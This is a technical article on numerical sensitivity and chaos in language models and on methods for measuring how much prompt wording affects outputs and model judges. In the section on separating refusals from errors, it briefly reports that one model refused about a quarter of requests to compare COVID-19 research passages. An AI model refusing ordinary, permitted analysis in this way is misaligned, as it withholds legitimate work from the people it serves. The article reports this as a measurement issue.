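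Attention can stretch a disturbance too. It gives each token a weighted average of vectors computed from the text so far, and a disturbance can change either the vectors or the weights. Averaging slightly changed vectors does not enlarge the change, although the matrices applied to them may. Changed weights can have a larger effect. Suppose a token's attention is split equally between two others whose values are +10 and −10, so that the average is 0. If a disturbance raises the +10 token's attention score by 0.02, the weights become 0.505 and 0.495 and the average becomes 0.1, five times the disturbance. In Jaca and colleagues' measurements, attention's largest stretch was above 1 in every layer and grew roughly with the square root of the number of tokens, so it about doubles when the text is four times as long.

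Normalisation works against this growth. The model divides each token's vector by the typical size of its entries, S, before passing it to attention or to the feed-forward block. This removes any part of a disturbance that only makes the vector longer or shorter. For example, (3, 4) and (3.03, 4.04) point in the same direction, so they are identical after normalisation. The division also scales the rest of the disturbance, shrinking it if S is greater than 1 and enlarging it if S is less than 1.

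A residual connection then adds the block's output to the vector that entered the block, so the original vector and its disturbance continue to the next layer whatever the block does. How much the disturbance still matters there depends on how fast the vector grows compared with the disturbance. Jones found that the two grow at nearly the same rate in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the vector grows much faster, so the disturbance from a change in one input token becomes an ever smaller fraction of it.

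Jaca and colleagues also followed disturbances of one token through complete layers. The disturbances grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed about the same size through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. In the middle layers, their size was almost exactly proportional to their starting size. A sudden change comes only later, when greedy decoding picks a single token from the logits.

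A network can stretch a disturbance by less than the product of its layers' largest stretches. If one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a largest stretch of 2, but together they leave every disturbance unchanged. Farid measured this effect at successive stages of training in two small Pythia models. In Pythia-70M, training raised the largest stretch of a typical layer from about 2 times to about 10 times, beyond the growth of the vector itself. But the alignment between the layers' most sensitive directions fell from 0.67 to 0.36, on a scale where 1 means that every layer passes its most stretched direction on to the next. The whole network therefore stretches disturbances far less than you would expect from multiplying the layers' largest stretches.

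### Identical text, then a sudden split

Jaca and colleagues then generated text with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, using greedy decoding to avoid random sampling. They used prompts that required long answers, such as a technical review of propulsion systems for interstellar travel. For each prompt, they added random disturbances to the embeddings, with a total length between 0.00025 and 0.0005, and compared the resulting text and hidden states (the vectors inside the model).

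In about 90% of the pairs, the two runs produced identical text at first. The disturbance was visible only in the hidden states, and the distance between those states sometimes shrank. Then the runs chose different tokens, the distance jumped, and the texts quickly diverged until they were about as different as they could get. This is the token flip described earlier, caused here by a disturbance to the input instead of a rounding difference between batches.

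While both runs are producing the same tokens, the disturbance has to come from the prompt at each step. Attention is the only part of the model that can carry it from the prompt to a later token. To test this, the researchers limited attention to a window of the most recent tokens and added a disturbance of 0.0001.

| Attention window | What happened | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| One token | The texts never split | No token receives information from earlier ones |
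| Very small | The texts split almost at once | The disturbed tokens make up most of what the model can use |
| Intermediate | The texts never split | The window fills with identical new tokens before any flip, and the disturbed prompt drops out of it |
| Large | The texts split after a delay | The disturbed prompt stays within the window |

The intermediate case is the most informative because the same disturbance had no lasting effect once the prompt had left the window. The experiment is somewhat artificial, since a model trained with full attention probably writes poor text when it can use only a few tokens, but it supports the claim that attention carries the disturbance forward.

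Jaca and colleagues tried to fit an exponential growth curve, d(t) = d₀·e^(λt), to the distance between runs, but it generally explained little of the variation because the distance changed in jumps. They therefore also measured sensitivity by counting the tokens before the first difference.

The delay could occur because the disturbance grows exponentially until it is large enough to flip a token, or because it stays about the same size until generation reaches a near-tie that it can overturn. Making the disturbance ten times larger would distinguish these explanations. If it grows exponentially, the split would come earlier by a fixed number of tokens, ln(10)/λ, where λ is the growth rate per token, however long the original delay was. If it stays about the same size, the delay should be about ten times shorter, because about ten times as many steps have a logit gap small enough to overturn.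 The shrinking distances before the split suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right.

These experiments have two weaknesses. The main tests of generated text used a single small model, which may not represent larger ones. The disturbances were also close to the limit of 16-bit arithmetic. Inside the layers, rounding hid any disturbance smaller than about 0.0005, and the disturbances added to the embeddings were no larger than that. The two figures are not directly comparable because they apply to different parts of the model, and Jaca and colleagues report that the layers still responded in proportion to disturbances of the sizes they chose. But rounding could have affected when some pairs split, and repeating the test in 32-bit arithmetic would show how much.

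### Disturbances at the scale of rounding

Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, studied much smaller disturbances. They worked mainly in 32-bit arithmetic with Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and measured the change in the last hidden state before the logits. They describe three regimes.

| Regime | Size of the disturbance | Effect on the last hidden state |
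|---|---|---|
| Constant | Below a threshold that depends on the input | Rounding removes it, and the result is identical bit for bit |
| Chaotic | Just large enough to survive rounding | Rounding errors dominate, and the direction of the disturbance hardly matters |
| Signal-dominated | Larger | The change depends on the direction of the disturbance, as the Jacobian predicts |

In a test of Llama-3.1-8B with the prompt "The capital of France is", the direction of a disturbance made little difference to how large it had to be to change the result. Based on the Jacobian, the model was expected to stretch a disturbance about 615 times in the most sensitive direction and almost completely suppress one in the least sensitive direction. But the largest disturbance that left the result unchanged was about 10⁻¹⁰ in both, and it mostly varied by a factor of about three across all 4,096 directions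 tested. At a disturbance of 0.1, however, the sensitive directions again had larger effects than the insensitive ones.

The boundaries between the regimes depend on the number format. Bfloat16 keeps fewer digits than 64-bit arithmetic, so it rounds away much larger disturbances. The same three regimes appeared in all the formats tested.

Islam and colleagues also adjusted a prompt's embeddings until the top two tokens had nearly equal logits, then tested about 40,000 nearby points on a flat grid, all within 10⁻⁸ along each axis. If the model's response were smooth at this scale, a simple line should separate the points where one token wins from those where the other does, but the grid broke up into 861 separate regions. Neighbouring points had different winners 16% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if a coin toss decided each point. Grids in two other planes gave similar results.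 So when two tokens are almost exactly tied, rounding largely determines which one wins.

### Where the huge sensitivity figures come from

Some published figures make language models look very unstable. Islam and colleagues report a mean instability of 8.84 million for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. They calculated this by increasing the disturbance in tiny steps and dividing each change in the last hidden state by the size of the step.

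The median was zero because most steps changed nothing. The hidden state stays the same for many steps, then jumps when a number rounds to a different value. Dividing a jump of 0.0001 by a step of one ten-billionth would give a million. A step ten times smaller would give ten million for the same jump, an effect the researchers point out. The largest movement of the hidden state over the whole range gives a better idea of the practical effect. It was about 0.015 in this case and below 0.0004 in the other three combinations of model and dataset.

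The logit gaps hardly moved either. They averaged between 0.54 and 0.98 in the four tests. In three tests the smallest gap in the range matched the average to four decimal places, and in the fourth it was 0.50, compared with an average of 0.54. A typical prompt was therefore far from a token flip. The researchers constructed the tie that produced the fragmented grid, so the grid shows what happens at a tie but not how often ties occur.

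Another of their results suggests that the underlying response is much smoother. When they repeated a measurement with small random noise added to the embeddings and averaged the results, the rounding errors largely cancelled out. For the most sensitive direction, a single measurement gave a stretch of more than 900. With ten or more noisy runs, the estimate settled near 600, close to the 615 that the Jacobian predicts. A stretch of 615 is still large, but thousands of times smaller than 8.84 million.

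The link between numerical instability and failures in multi-agent systems, in which several language models work together on a task, is conjecture. Islam and colleagues cite reports that such systems fail to converge in 23% of tasks and fail to repeat their results in 31%. They hypothesise that numerical instability causes a significant fraction of these failures, and in their discussion they make the stronger claim that it explains the failure rates. But their experiments tested single models and did not trace any multi-agent failure to rounding. Agents commonly exchange text, so a rounding difference in one agent can affect another only after it has changed a token. Showing that rounding is responsible would also require ruling out ordinary causes, such as random sampling or an ambiguous instruction.

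### Why the word "chaos" is difficult to justify

Language models fit the mathematical definition of chaos poorly, for reasons that Farid sets out in his survey of language models as dynamical systems.

A forward pass is short. Models have between 6 and about 100 layers, each with its own weights, whereas a Lyapunov exponent describes the long-run behaviour of one repeated rule. Researchers therefore use a finite-time Lyapunov exponent. For K steps it is

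Λ = (1/K) · log σ

where σ is the largest stretch over all K steps together. A positive value means that some disturbance grew over those steps. Growth alone does not establish chaos, since the rule x → 2x also has a positive exponent.

During generation, tokens are discrete. A disturbance to the embeddings can be arbitrarily small, but it has no effect on the text until it flips a token, and then the effect is suddenly large. Jaca and colleagues accept that this prevents a robust estimate of the Lyapunov exponent.

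The state also grows with every token, so generation never returns to an earlier state. When researchers describe a model as stuck in a loop, they are describing only its recent tokens, not the whole context.

Jaca and colleagues also plotted when the hidden states come close to earlier ones, and estimated the dimension of the path the states follow. In the last layer, both results resembled those of known chaotic systems. However, the estimated dimension depended on how they measured distance, and they treat it as a sign of structure rather than an exact value. They reasonably conclude that their results are evidence for the possibility of chaos.

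### From random networks to trained models

The idea of chaos in neural networks is older than language models. Farid traces it to work from 1988 on random recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves. In 2016 researchers extended the idea to deep networks with random weights. They asked what happens to two nearly identical inputs as they pass through the layers, and found that in a very wide network each layer multiplies a measure of the difference by roughly the same factor:

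χ = σ² · E[φ′²]

Here σ² is the variance of the weights (suitably scaled), φ′ is the slope of the function each neuron applies to its input, and E is an average over typical inputs. If χ is 0.9, only about 0.5% of the difference remains after 50 layers, so the two inputs produce nearly the same result. If χ is 1.1, the difference grows about 117 times. The boundary at χ = 1 is often called the edge of chaos, and very deep networks can be trained only if they start near it.

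This theory has been proved for idealised networks before training. It helps engineers choose initial weights, but training changes those weights, so the theory does not show that a trained language model is chaotic.

Li, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models*, tried to apply the idea to trained models. They proposed a quasi-Lyapunov exponent, which compares the size of a disturbance at layer m with its size at a later layer n:

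λ = (1/(n − m)) · ln(size at layer n / size at layer m)

The term includes "quasi" because a model has a limited number of layers and each applies a different function. In their main demonstration, the researchers gave the sentence "Cats are animals" to Qwen2-14B, a 40-layer model. They changed one number in one layer and checked which numbers in the next layer changed by more than that amount. Early layers mostly reduced the disturbance, and later ones mostly enlarged it. The researchers also defined an exponent for generated text but did not measure it in their experiments.

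This pattern seems to contradict Jaca and colleagues, who saw disturbances grow in the early layers and shrink in the last ones. The two teams used different models and measured different things. One team measured how individual numbers responded to a change made one layer earlier, while the other measured the total size of a disturbance that started at the embeddings. One sentence is too little evidence to decide which pattern is typical.

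In another experiment, Li and colleagues set the smallest 5% of the numbers in every layer's output to zero, and accuracy on 11,528 Chinese multiple-choice questions fell by more than 20%. They interpret this as sensitivity to initial conditions, in which a chaotic system amplifies a single small change without further interference. But the experiment interferes at every layer, which could reduce accuracy even if the model isn't chaotic.

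### A loop in which chaos can be measured

Jones made the question easier to study by modifying the loop to remove the discrete tokens. The model receives a fixed prompt followed by one embedding and computes the probabilities of the next token. The program then averages all the token embeddings, weighted by those probabilities, instead of choosing one token. The average replaces the previous embedding, and the calculation repeats. The input never gets longer, and the state can change by arbitrarily small amounts. A reasoning method called Soft Thinking feeds back similar averages, so the loop has some practical relevance.

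To measure the Lyapunov exponent, Jones ran a second copy of the loop from a starting point about 0.000001 away. After every step, the program recorded how much the distance between the two copies had changed, then reset it to its original size to keep it small. Jones counted a setting as chaotic if the average growth was positive and the loop did not repeat within 32 steps.

Temperature alone produced chaos in 11 of 14 models tested on regular grids of settings. Steering, which adds a fixed vector to the model's internal state, also produced chaos in models as large as Llama-3.3-70B. Chaotic settings lay next to settings where the loop repeated itself. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the most probable tokens at each step of one repeating loop read "is it is it" without end, while those of a chaotic loop alternate irregularly between paragraphs that begin "The question" and "The existence". In one map of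 settings for this model, the median exponent in the chaotic region was 0.30 per step. At that rate, a difference doubles about every 2.3 steps, and a rounding difference of 10⁻¹⁶ grows as large as the state in roughly 120 steps.

A finite run cannot prove that a loop never repeats. Jones continued random samples of chaotic loops for 100,000 steps. In one map 92% of them were still chaotic, and in another 74%. Nearly all the others had settled into a repeating pattern, in some cases after tens of thousands of steps.

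Rounding can also produce a false exponent, just as it inflates the instability figures for Llama. If rounding moves the two copies apart by more than their starting distance, the measurement shows growth even where there is none. Repeating the measurement with a smaller starting distance exposes the error, because a real exponent stays the same while a false one rises by about 2.3 for every tenfold reduction. Jones used this check to explain false positive exponents in early tests of 70-billion-parameter models, which came from a single step computed at lower precision.

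### When chaos is impossible

The loop's Jacobian shows where chaos can and cannot occur. Jones splits it into three factors:

DF = (1/T) · Σ · J

J is the Jacobian of the whole network. Σ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the model's probabilities, which measures how widely the probability is spread over tokens with different embeddings. T is the temperature.

At a high enough temperature, 1/T is so small that the loop shrinks every difference. All starting points then lead to the same fixed state, so chaos is impossible. This is proven only for temperatures far above those where chaos actually stops. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the proof applies only above a temperature of at least 2,700, while the highest temperature at which chaos appeared in the tests without steering was about 1.9.

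At low temperatures 1/T is large, but one token usually has almost all the probability, so Σ is tiny. With only two candidate tokens, of probabilities p and 1 − p, the combined factor is proportional to p(1 − p)/T. At a temperature of 0.1, a logit gap of 1 gives 0.00045 and a gap of 0.01 gives 2.5, more than 5,000 times as much. Low temperature therefore rules out chaos only if the loop stays away from near-ties. At temperature zero, ignoring ties, the loop can take only finitely many values, so it must eventually repeat. In four long tests without steering, chaos appeared at temperatures between about 0.63 and 1.9, mixed with settings where the loop repeated.

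The exponent also predicted the effect of rounding. Jones ran each loop twice in 64-bit arithmetic, changing only how the computer grouped the loops into batches. The two runs separated by more than 1% in 190 of 192 chaotic loops, close to the step that the exponent implied, and stayed together in 182 of 192 repeating loops. In bfloat16, the runs separated within one or two steps for almost all loops of both kinds, so the difference between the two kinds was no longer visible.

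This doesn't show that a chatbot is chaotic, because a chatbot feeds back whole tokens and its context grows. Jones calls ordinary sampled generation a different system. He also tested whether chaos in the loop predicts worse answers in normal use. On 4,000 multiplication problems, Qwen2.5-7B was 7.1 percentage points less accurate on prompts whose loop was chaotic. But those problems were also harder, and the gap disappeared after he accounted for difficulty.

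### What researchers have established

Farid labels each link between language models and dynamical systems as proved, measured or conjectured. The summary below combines his labels with the other results.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Wide networks with random weights have a boundary between shrinking and enlarging differences | Proved |
| The continuous loop cannot be chaotic above a certain temperature | Proved |
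| The continuous loop has stable repeating patterns at some settings | Proved with computer assistance for a few patterns in one small model |
| The continuous loop has positive finite-time Lyapunov exponents | Measured in models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters |
| Training makes each layer stretch disturbances more | Measured in two small models |
| Ordinary generated texts separate after a tiny disturbance | Measured, mainly in one small model |
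| Some prompts lead into repeating loops and others do not, like starting points on either side of a watershed | Conjectured |
| Differences grow exponentially during ordinary generation | Not established |

The last row needs explaining because Farid lists the divergence of nearby generations as measured but also says that nobody has measured the Lyapunov exponent of ordinary generation. Both can be true because researchers have observed that texts separate but have not found a steady exponential rate of separation.

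Ordinary language models are therefore sensitive to small changes, but no one has shown that they are chaotic in the strict sense. The term fits the continuous loop much better.

### Do noise and chaos make a model indeterministic?

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that language models are intrinsically indeterministic. They say that computers round numbers and large parallel systems add them in an arbitrary order, so each run contains a little numerical noise, which the network's chaotic dynamics amplify into visible differences. They conclude that each conversation is unrepeatable, and that this may bring such systems closer to living things and help explain their abilities.

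The first part of the argument resembles what happens on a busy server, where a customer who cannot control the batch cannot repeat the run. But the argument does not establish that the model itself is indeterministic. Even chaotic amplification turns identical inputs into identical outputs, so all the variation has to come from the noise. Engineers can remove that noise with batch-invariant kernels, as they did in the Feynman test. Karelin and colleagues acknowledge that the causes can be traced and that deterministic algorithms exist. They object on practical grounds that these algorithms are usually slower and may be impractical for the most advanced models.

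They also propose testing whether randomness plays a constructive role by removing it. If the system's behaviour stays the same, the randomness plays no such role. Accidental rounding noise appears to fail this test, since models still produce fluent and useful answers on servers that give repeatable outputs. Deliberate sampling is a better candidate for a constructive role, but a fixed seed makes it repeatable too.

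### A reworded prompt is a much larger change

Most of these experiments change embeddings by less than any change of wording could. A slightly altered embedding usually matches no token in the vocabulary. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Jones found that the two most distant token embeddings were 1.21 apart. Distances in other models differ, but replacing one word with another probably changes the embedding hundreds of times more than the changes of about 0.0004 that Jaca and colleagues used. An added word or space can also move every later token to a new position.

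With a change of that size, the two answers may differ from the first token. Jaca and colleagues kept their disturbances small enough to avoid this, because otherwise they would in effect have been comparing two unrelated prompts. The Jacobian is also less useful for such changes, since it predicts the effect of very small ones and may be badly wrong for large ones.

A change of wording almost certainly falls in the signal-dominated regime. The answer changes mainly because the model computes different logits from different tokens, and rounding matters only if the new logits are nearly tied. More precise arithmetic would therefore do little to make a model less sensitive to wording.

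In the continuous loop, changing the prompt affected which settings were chaotic much more than changing the starting vectors did. When Jones kept the prompt but started the loop from random vectors, 99% of the settings kept their label as chaotic or not. When he changed the prompt, chaos still appeared, but the chaotic settings overlapped with the original ones by only 1 to 37%. The prompt is part of the rule that the loop repeats, so rewording it changes the rule as well as the behaviour.

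Rewording a prompt can also change what the user is asking for. "List the causes of the war" and "List the main causes of the war" differ by one word, but a good answer to the second should probably be shorter. Someone therefore has to decide whether two wordings mean the same thing before treating a different answer as a fault. Changing an embedding by 0.0004 doesn't change the request, so any change it makes to the answer is unwanted.

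## Measuring how much the wording of a prompt matters

Most services' outputs also vary between runs of the same prompt, so a tester has to run each wording several times and compare how much outputs differ between wordings with how much they differ between repeats of the same wording.

### A procedure for testing an application

1. Collect a few hundred real inputs, ideally a random sample from the application's logs. Inputs that developers invent are usually tidier than what users type.
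2. Write several prompt variants and check that they keep the meaning.
3. Run every variant on every input several times, with the same model and settings.
4. Score every output in the same way.

Most applications combine fixed instructions with text from a user, and a tester can reword either. Rewording the instructions shows how much the output depends on the developer's phrasing. Rewording the user's text shows whether two users who ask for the same thing in different words will get the same answer. It is better to vary one at a time, because otherwise the tester can't tell which change affected the output.

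Checking that a variant keeps the original prompt's meaning takes the most care. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a variant if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. That test works for exam questions but is harder to apply to instructions with no single right answer. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) had a language model write four rewordings of each prompt, then asked three people whether each pair of prompts required the same task. The ratings averaged 76 out of 100, so some of the differences the paper then measured may reflect differences in meaning.

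Rewording a prompt can also reverse the meaning of an answer. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) withdrew the first version of their test in *JudgeSense* partly because one prompt asked whether a text contained errors while others asked whether it was accurate. "Yes" meant opposite things in the two cases, so a model that answered both correctly counted as inconsistent. They noticed the fault because every model seemed to change its answers at nearly the same rate.

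Each variant needs at least two runs per input, unless the server guarantees repeatable answers. Mixing the order of the runs also helps, because if one variant runs only on Monday and another only on Tuesday, any change caused by a model update on Monday night will look like an effect of wording.

Testers should count refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong answers. In one of Bellibatlu and colleagues' tasks, models compared passages from COVID-19 research. Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of the requests, while 23 of the other 24 models refused none. If a tester counts refusals as errors, a safety filter that reacts to certain words will look like a gap in the model's knowledge.

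### Separating wording from chance

Take one test item that a model gets right with probability p1 under variant 1 and p2 under variant 2. Two runs disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. For two runs of the same variant this has probability 2p(1 − p), because either run can be the one that is right. The average over the two variants is

within = p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)

For one run of each variant, the probability of disagreement is

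between = p1(1 − p2) + p2(1 − p1)

Subtracting the first expression from the second cancels the single p1 and p2 terms and leaves

between − within = p1² − 2p1p2 + p2² = (p1 − p2)²

Suppose the model gets an item right 90% of the time under one wording and 60% under another. Two runs with the first wording disagree 18% of the time, and two runs with the second disagree 48% of the time, for an average of 33%. Two runs with different wordings disagree 42% of the time. The 9-point increase over that average equals the square of the difference in accuracy (0.3² = 0.09). A tester who ran each wording once might attribute the whole 42% to the wording, although most of that disagreement would have occurred without any rewording.

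The same subtraction works on averages over a whole test set. If repeated runs of the same wording disagree on 4% of items and runs with different wordings disagree on 11%, wording accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points.

An excess of 7 points could come from the success probability swinging from 0 to 1, or back, on 7% of the items, or from it moving by about 26 points on every item, since 0.26² is about 0.07. The 26-point shift doesn't fit this example, where repeats disagree only 4% of the time. An item whose success probability moves by 26 points can't be near-certain under both wordings, so its repeats would disagree at least 19% of the time on average. Most of the 7 points must therefore come from a small number of items whose success probability swings almost all the way between 0 and 1, and a tester can find them by looking at the repeated runs item by item.

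For tasks with more than two possible answers, Bellibatlu and colleagues give the excess as half the sum of the squared differences between the two variants' probabilities for each answer. They point out that almost any two prompts produce slightly different probabilities, so a statistically significant excess means little by itself. They chose 2 points as the smallest excess worth caring about.

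The excess also depends on how the application picks tokens. Suppose the answer depends on two nearly tied tokens, and a rewording moves the correct token from 0.1 logits ahead to 0.1 behind. With greedy decoding, the answer changes from always right to always wrong. With sampling at temperature 1, the probability of success falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, which gives an excess of a quarter of a percentage point. Testers should therefore use the same settings as their application.

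Random variation can hide sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate the coherence of summaries, first through a direct connection and then through an agent harness, a program that manages the model's work and doesn't let the user set the temperature. Agreement between repeats of the same prompt fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and agreement between wordings fell from 79.2% to 56.0%. The extra disagreement from changing the wording shrank from about 21 points to 12, even though both kinds of agreement had fallen. The researchers draw no conclusions about a model on a task where its repeats agree less than 90% of the time.

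### Flip rate and average accuracy

The flip rate is the share of test items whose answer changes between two prompt variants. It was 11% in the example above, including the 4 points that come from chance. Another common measure is the standard deviation of the variants' average accuracies. A standard deviation of 2 points means that a typical variant scores about 2 points above or below the overall average.

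These measures can give opposite impressions of the same data. Suppose a model answers 200 questions under two variants.

| | Right under variant 2 | Wrong under variant 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Right under variant 1** | 140 | 20 |
| **Wrong under variant 1** | 20 | 20 |

Both variants score 80%, so the standard deviation is zero. But 40 of the 200 questions changed between right and wrong, a flip rate of at least 20%. The rate could be higher, because the 20 questions that were wrong both times may have had different wrong answers. These flips may not matter to a developer comparing two models on average accuracy, but they should matter a lot to a bank that uses the model to assess loan applications, because two similar applicants could get different decisions.

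The mean score for each variant also varies by chance. If two runs of the same prompt disagree on 4% of items, the average variance per item is half that, 0.02. The mean score from one run over 200 items then has a standard error of √(0.02/200), or 1 percentage point, so a spread of 1 point between variants would be no evidence that wording affects the mean. With eight runs per variant, the standard error falls to about 0.35 points.

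### What one character did to older models

The most dramatic figures date from 2024 and describe models that are now several generations old. *A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites research from that year in which formatting alone moved accuracy by up to 76 points, an extreme case even then. The University of Southern California's "butterfly effect" study, which included a test of adding a single space to the prompt, is also from 2024.

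Many test prompts include a few solved examples before the real question. Su and colleagues varied only the character that separates these examples, an even smaller change than a new format. They tried 30 punctuation marks and symbols on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to mathematics.

| Model | Accuracy gap between the best and worst separator |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.3 points |
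| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.5 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 points |

Depending on the separator, any of the three small models could rank first. A larger model was no less sensitive to this choice. On a set of common-sense questions, the gap was 29 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 40 points for the 70-billion-parameter version.

The gap between the best and worst scores exaggerates the effect of a typical choice, and it can widen but never narrow as testers try more characters. GPT-4o scored 78.6% with "@" and 33.0% with "?", but its average was 69.3%. The standard deviation over all 30 characters was 8.8 points, and the question mark accounts for more than half of the variance. Without it, the standard deviation would be just under 6 points, which is still large for a character that carries no information.

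There was also a cheap remedy. When the prompt stated which character separated the examples, Qwen2.5-7B gained 14.2 points on MMLU.

### Is the scoring at fault?

A model can give the right answer in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. If the program looks for the letter B and the model writes out the text of option B, the program marks the answer wrong. Under strict scoring, rewording the prompt can therefore lower the measured accuracy by changing only the form of the answers.

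In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity arises this way. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored most of the answers twice, once with conventional methods and once with another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was given the correct answer and checked whether the response matched it. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which counts the option that the model assigns the highest probability as its answer, without having the model write one.

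On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The rankings of four open models also became more consistent across templates, with the average correlation between rankings rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

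Their results for mathematics problems suggest that strict scoring caused the high measured sensitivity, and that using a model judge isn't the only way to avoid it. The conventional scoring program for those problems could recognise equivalent expressions, such as a fraction written in two ways, and its scores showed about as little sensitivity as the judge's did.

*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) adds evidence that log-likelihood scores depend on how the answer options are phrased. Its method, ParaEval, scores each option by its most favourable paraphrase. This narrowed the gap between scores on the English and Spanish versions of the same tests in four open models with 70 to 120 billion parameters, so phrasing still affects scores at that size.

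But Hua and colleagues mainly measured average accuracy, and their human check is less reassuring about individual answers. People marked the responses to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Overall, 27% of questions were answered correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. Strict automatic scoring can't explain these changes, because people did the marking.

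The researchers take these figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact, which fairly describes the averages. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of questions changed at least once, but twelve templates gave each question many chances to change. Assuming that accuracy on the sample was the usual 90%, the agreement statistics imply that any two templates disagreed on only about 4% of questions, and whether that is minimal depends on the application.

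Scoring may also explain part of the separator results. GPT-4o scored 33% with a question mark as the separator, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, and it seems unlikely that the model had lost its knowledge of history and mathematics. But Su and colleagues also found that good separators directed more of a model's attention to the relevant parts of the examples, which suggests that scoring doesn't explain the whole effect. An engineer who sees a large drop after a small change should read twenty of the failed outputs before drawing conclusions.

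### Model judges are sensitive too

A model judge also has a prompt, so its verdicts may depend on that prompt's wording. Hua and colleagues repeated one benchmark with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got almost the same scores. Changing the judge doesn't test whether rewording its prompt would affect the scores.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the effect of rewording instructions on 25 judge models, using 880 items that people had already labelled. Each judge evaluated every item four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded version, and nothing else changed. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" Almost all the judges ran at temperature zero.

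| Judge's task | Possible answers | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two responses | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | A or B | 3.4 points |

These figures are averages after subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself. The loss was largest on the rating task, mostly because a five-point scale offers more ways to disagree. When the researchers grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. Most disagreements on the full scale were by a single point.

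The averages are less certain than they would be with 25 independent judges, because many of the judge models come from the same few companies. Models from one company tend to share training data and behave similarly. After accounting for this, the researchers could show only for coherence and factual correctness that the loss exceeded their 2-point threshold. The test also included no OpenAI models.

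Some newer judges were much more consistent. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same coherence rating under both wordings for 84% of summaries, compared with 69% for an older Gemini Flash model. But Llama 4 Scout, also fairly recent, did so for only 64%. Size didn't predict consistency among three Qwen3 models of 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

Subasic and colleagues report larger effects. They gave five judge models five wordings of each instruction and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.89 when the same prompt was repeated. Across wordings, it averaged 0.40 in their results table, though their text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

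Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so a kappa of 0.40 means that fewer than 60% of verdicts changed. If a judge answers "yes" to 95% of items, two sets of verdicts will agree about 90% of the time by chance, and a few changed verdicts are enough to lower kappa. Kappa also treats scores of 7 and 8 on a ten-point scale as a complete disagreement. Still, people's kappa was twice as high, and the judges did badly on yes-or-no questions about dialogue quality as well as on rating scales. They were most stable when checking whether an answer followed from the supplied evidence, with an average kappa of 0.69.

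None of this overturns the finding about strict scoring. Hua and colleagues gave the judge a correct answer and asked only whether the response matched it, and the judge's verdicts closely agreed with people's. A fixed judge prompt also applies the same standard to every variant, so a slightly harsh standard lowers all the scores but probably leaves their order much the same. The risk is greater for open-ended quality ratings, where the judge has no reference answer, and greatest when someone compares scores from two tests after rewording the judge's instructions between them.

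Averaging verdicts over several judge prompts makes them more stable but multiplies the cost. Subasic and colleagues found that a selective version achieved 86% of the stability of always using all five prompts, at about twice the cost of a single verdict.

### Reasoning models on exam questions

In at least one setting, exam-style questions answered by models that reason at length first, the wording of instructions now has little effect on average accuracy. The figures below are for three open reasoning models, each tested with prompts that differed in wording, level of detail, position of the problem and requested answer format. Each prompt's score was averaged over eight runs, and the figures are the standard deviations of these averages across prompts, in points.

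| Benchmark | Nemotron 3 Nano | Qwen3-30B-Thinking | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 0.42 | 0.59 | 1.91 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder version of MMLU) | 0.41 | 0.31 | 1.46 |
| Competition mathematics | 0.77 | 0.51 | 1.14 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.83 | 1.05 | 1.02 |

All the values lie between 0.3 and 1.9 points, compared with 8.8 for GPT-4o in the separator test. The two tests used different questions and different kinds of change, so the ratio doesn't measure progress, but the difference is still large. Training may explain some of it, since Nemotron 3 Nano's training included varied prompts and formats meant to reduce this sensitivity. Some of the remaining spread is probably chance, because averages over eight runs still vary a little.

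Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on questions from the American law school admission test. The study used three prompt styles, which differed from one another much more than paraphrases do. One asked only the question, one gave the model the role of an expert instructor with a method to follow, and one told it to give only the letter of the answer. The table gives accuracy on 1,037 questions for four of the models.

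| Model | Question only | Expert role and method | Letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.3% | 93.2% |
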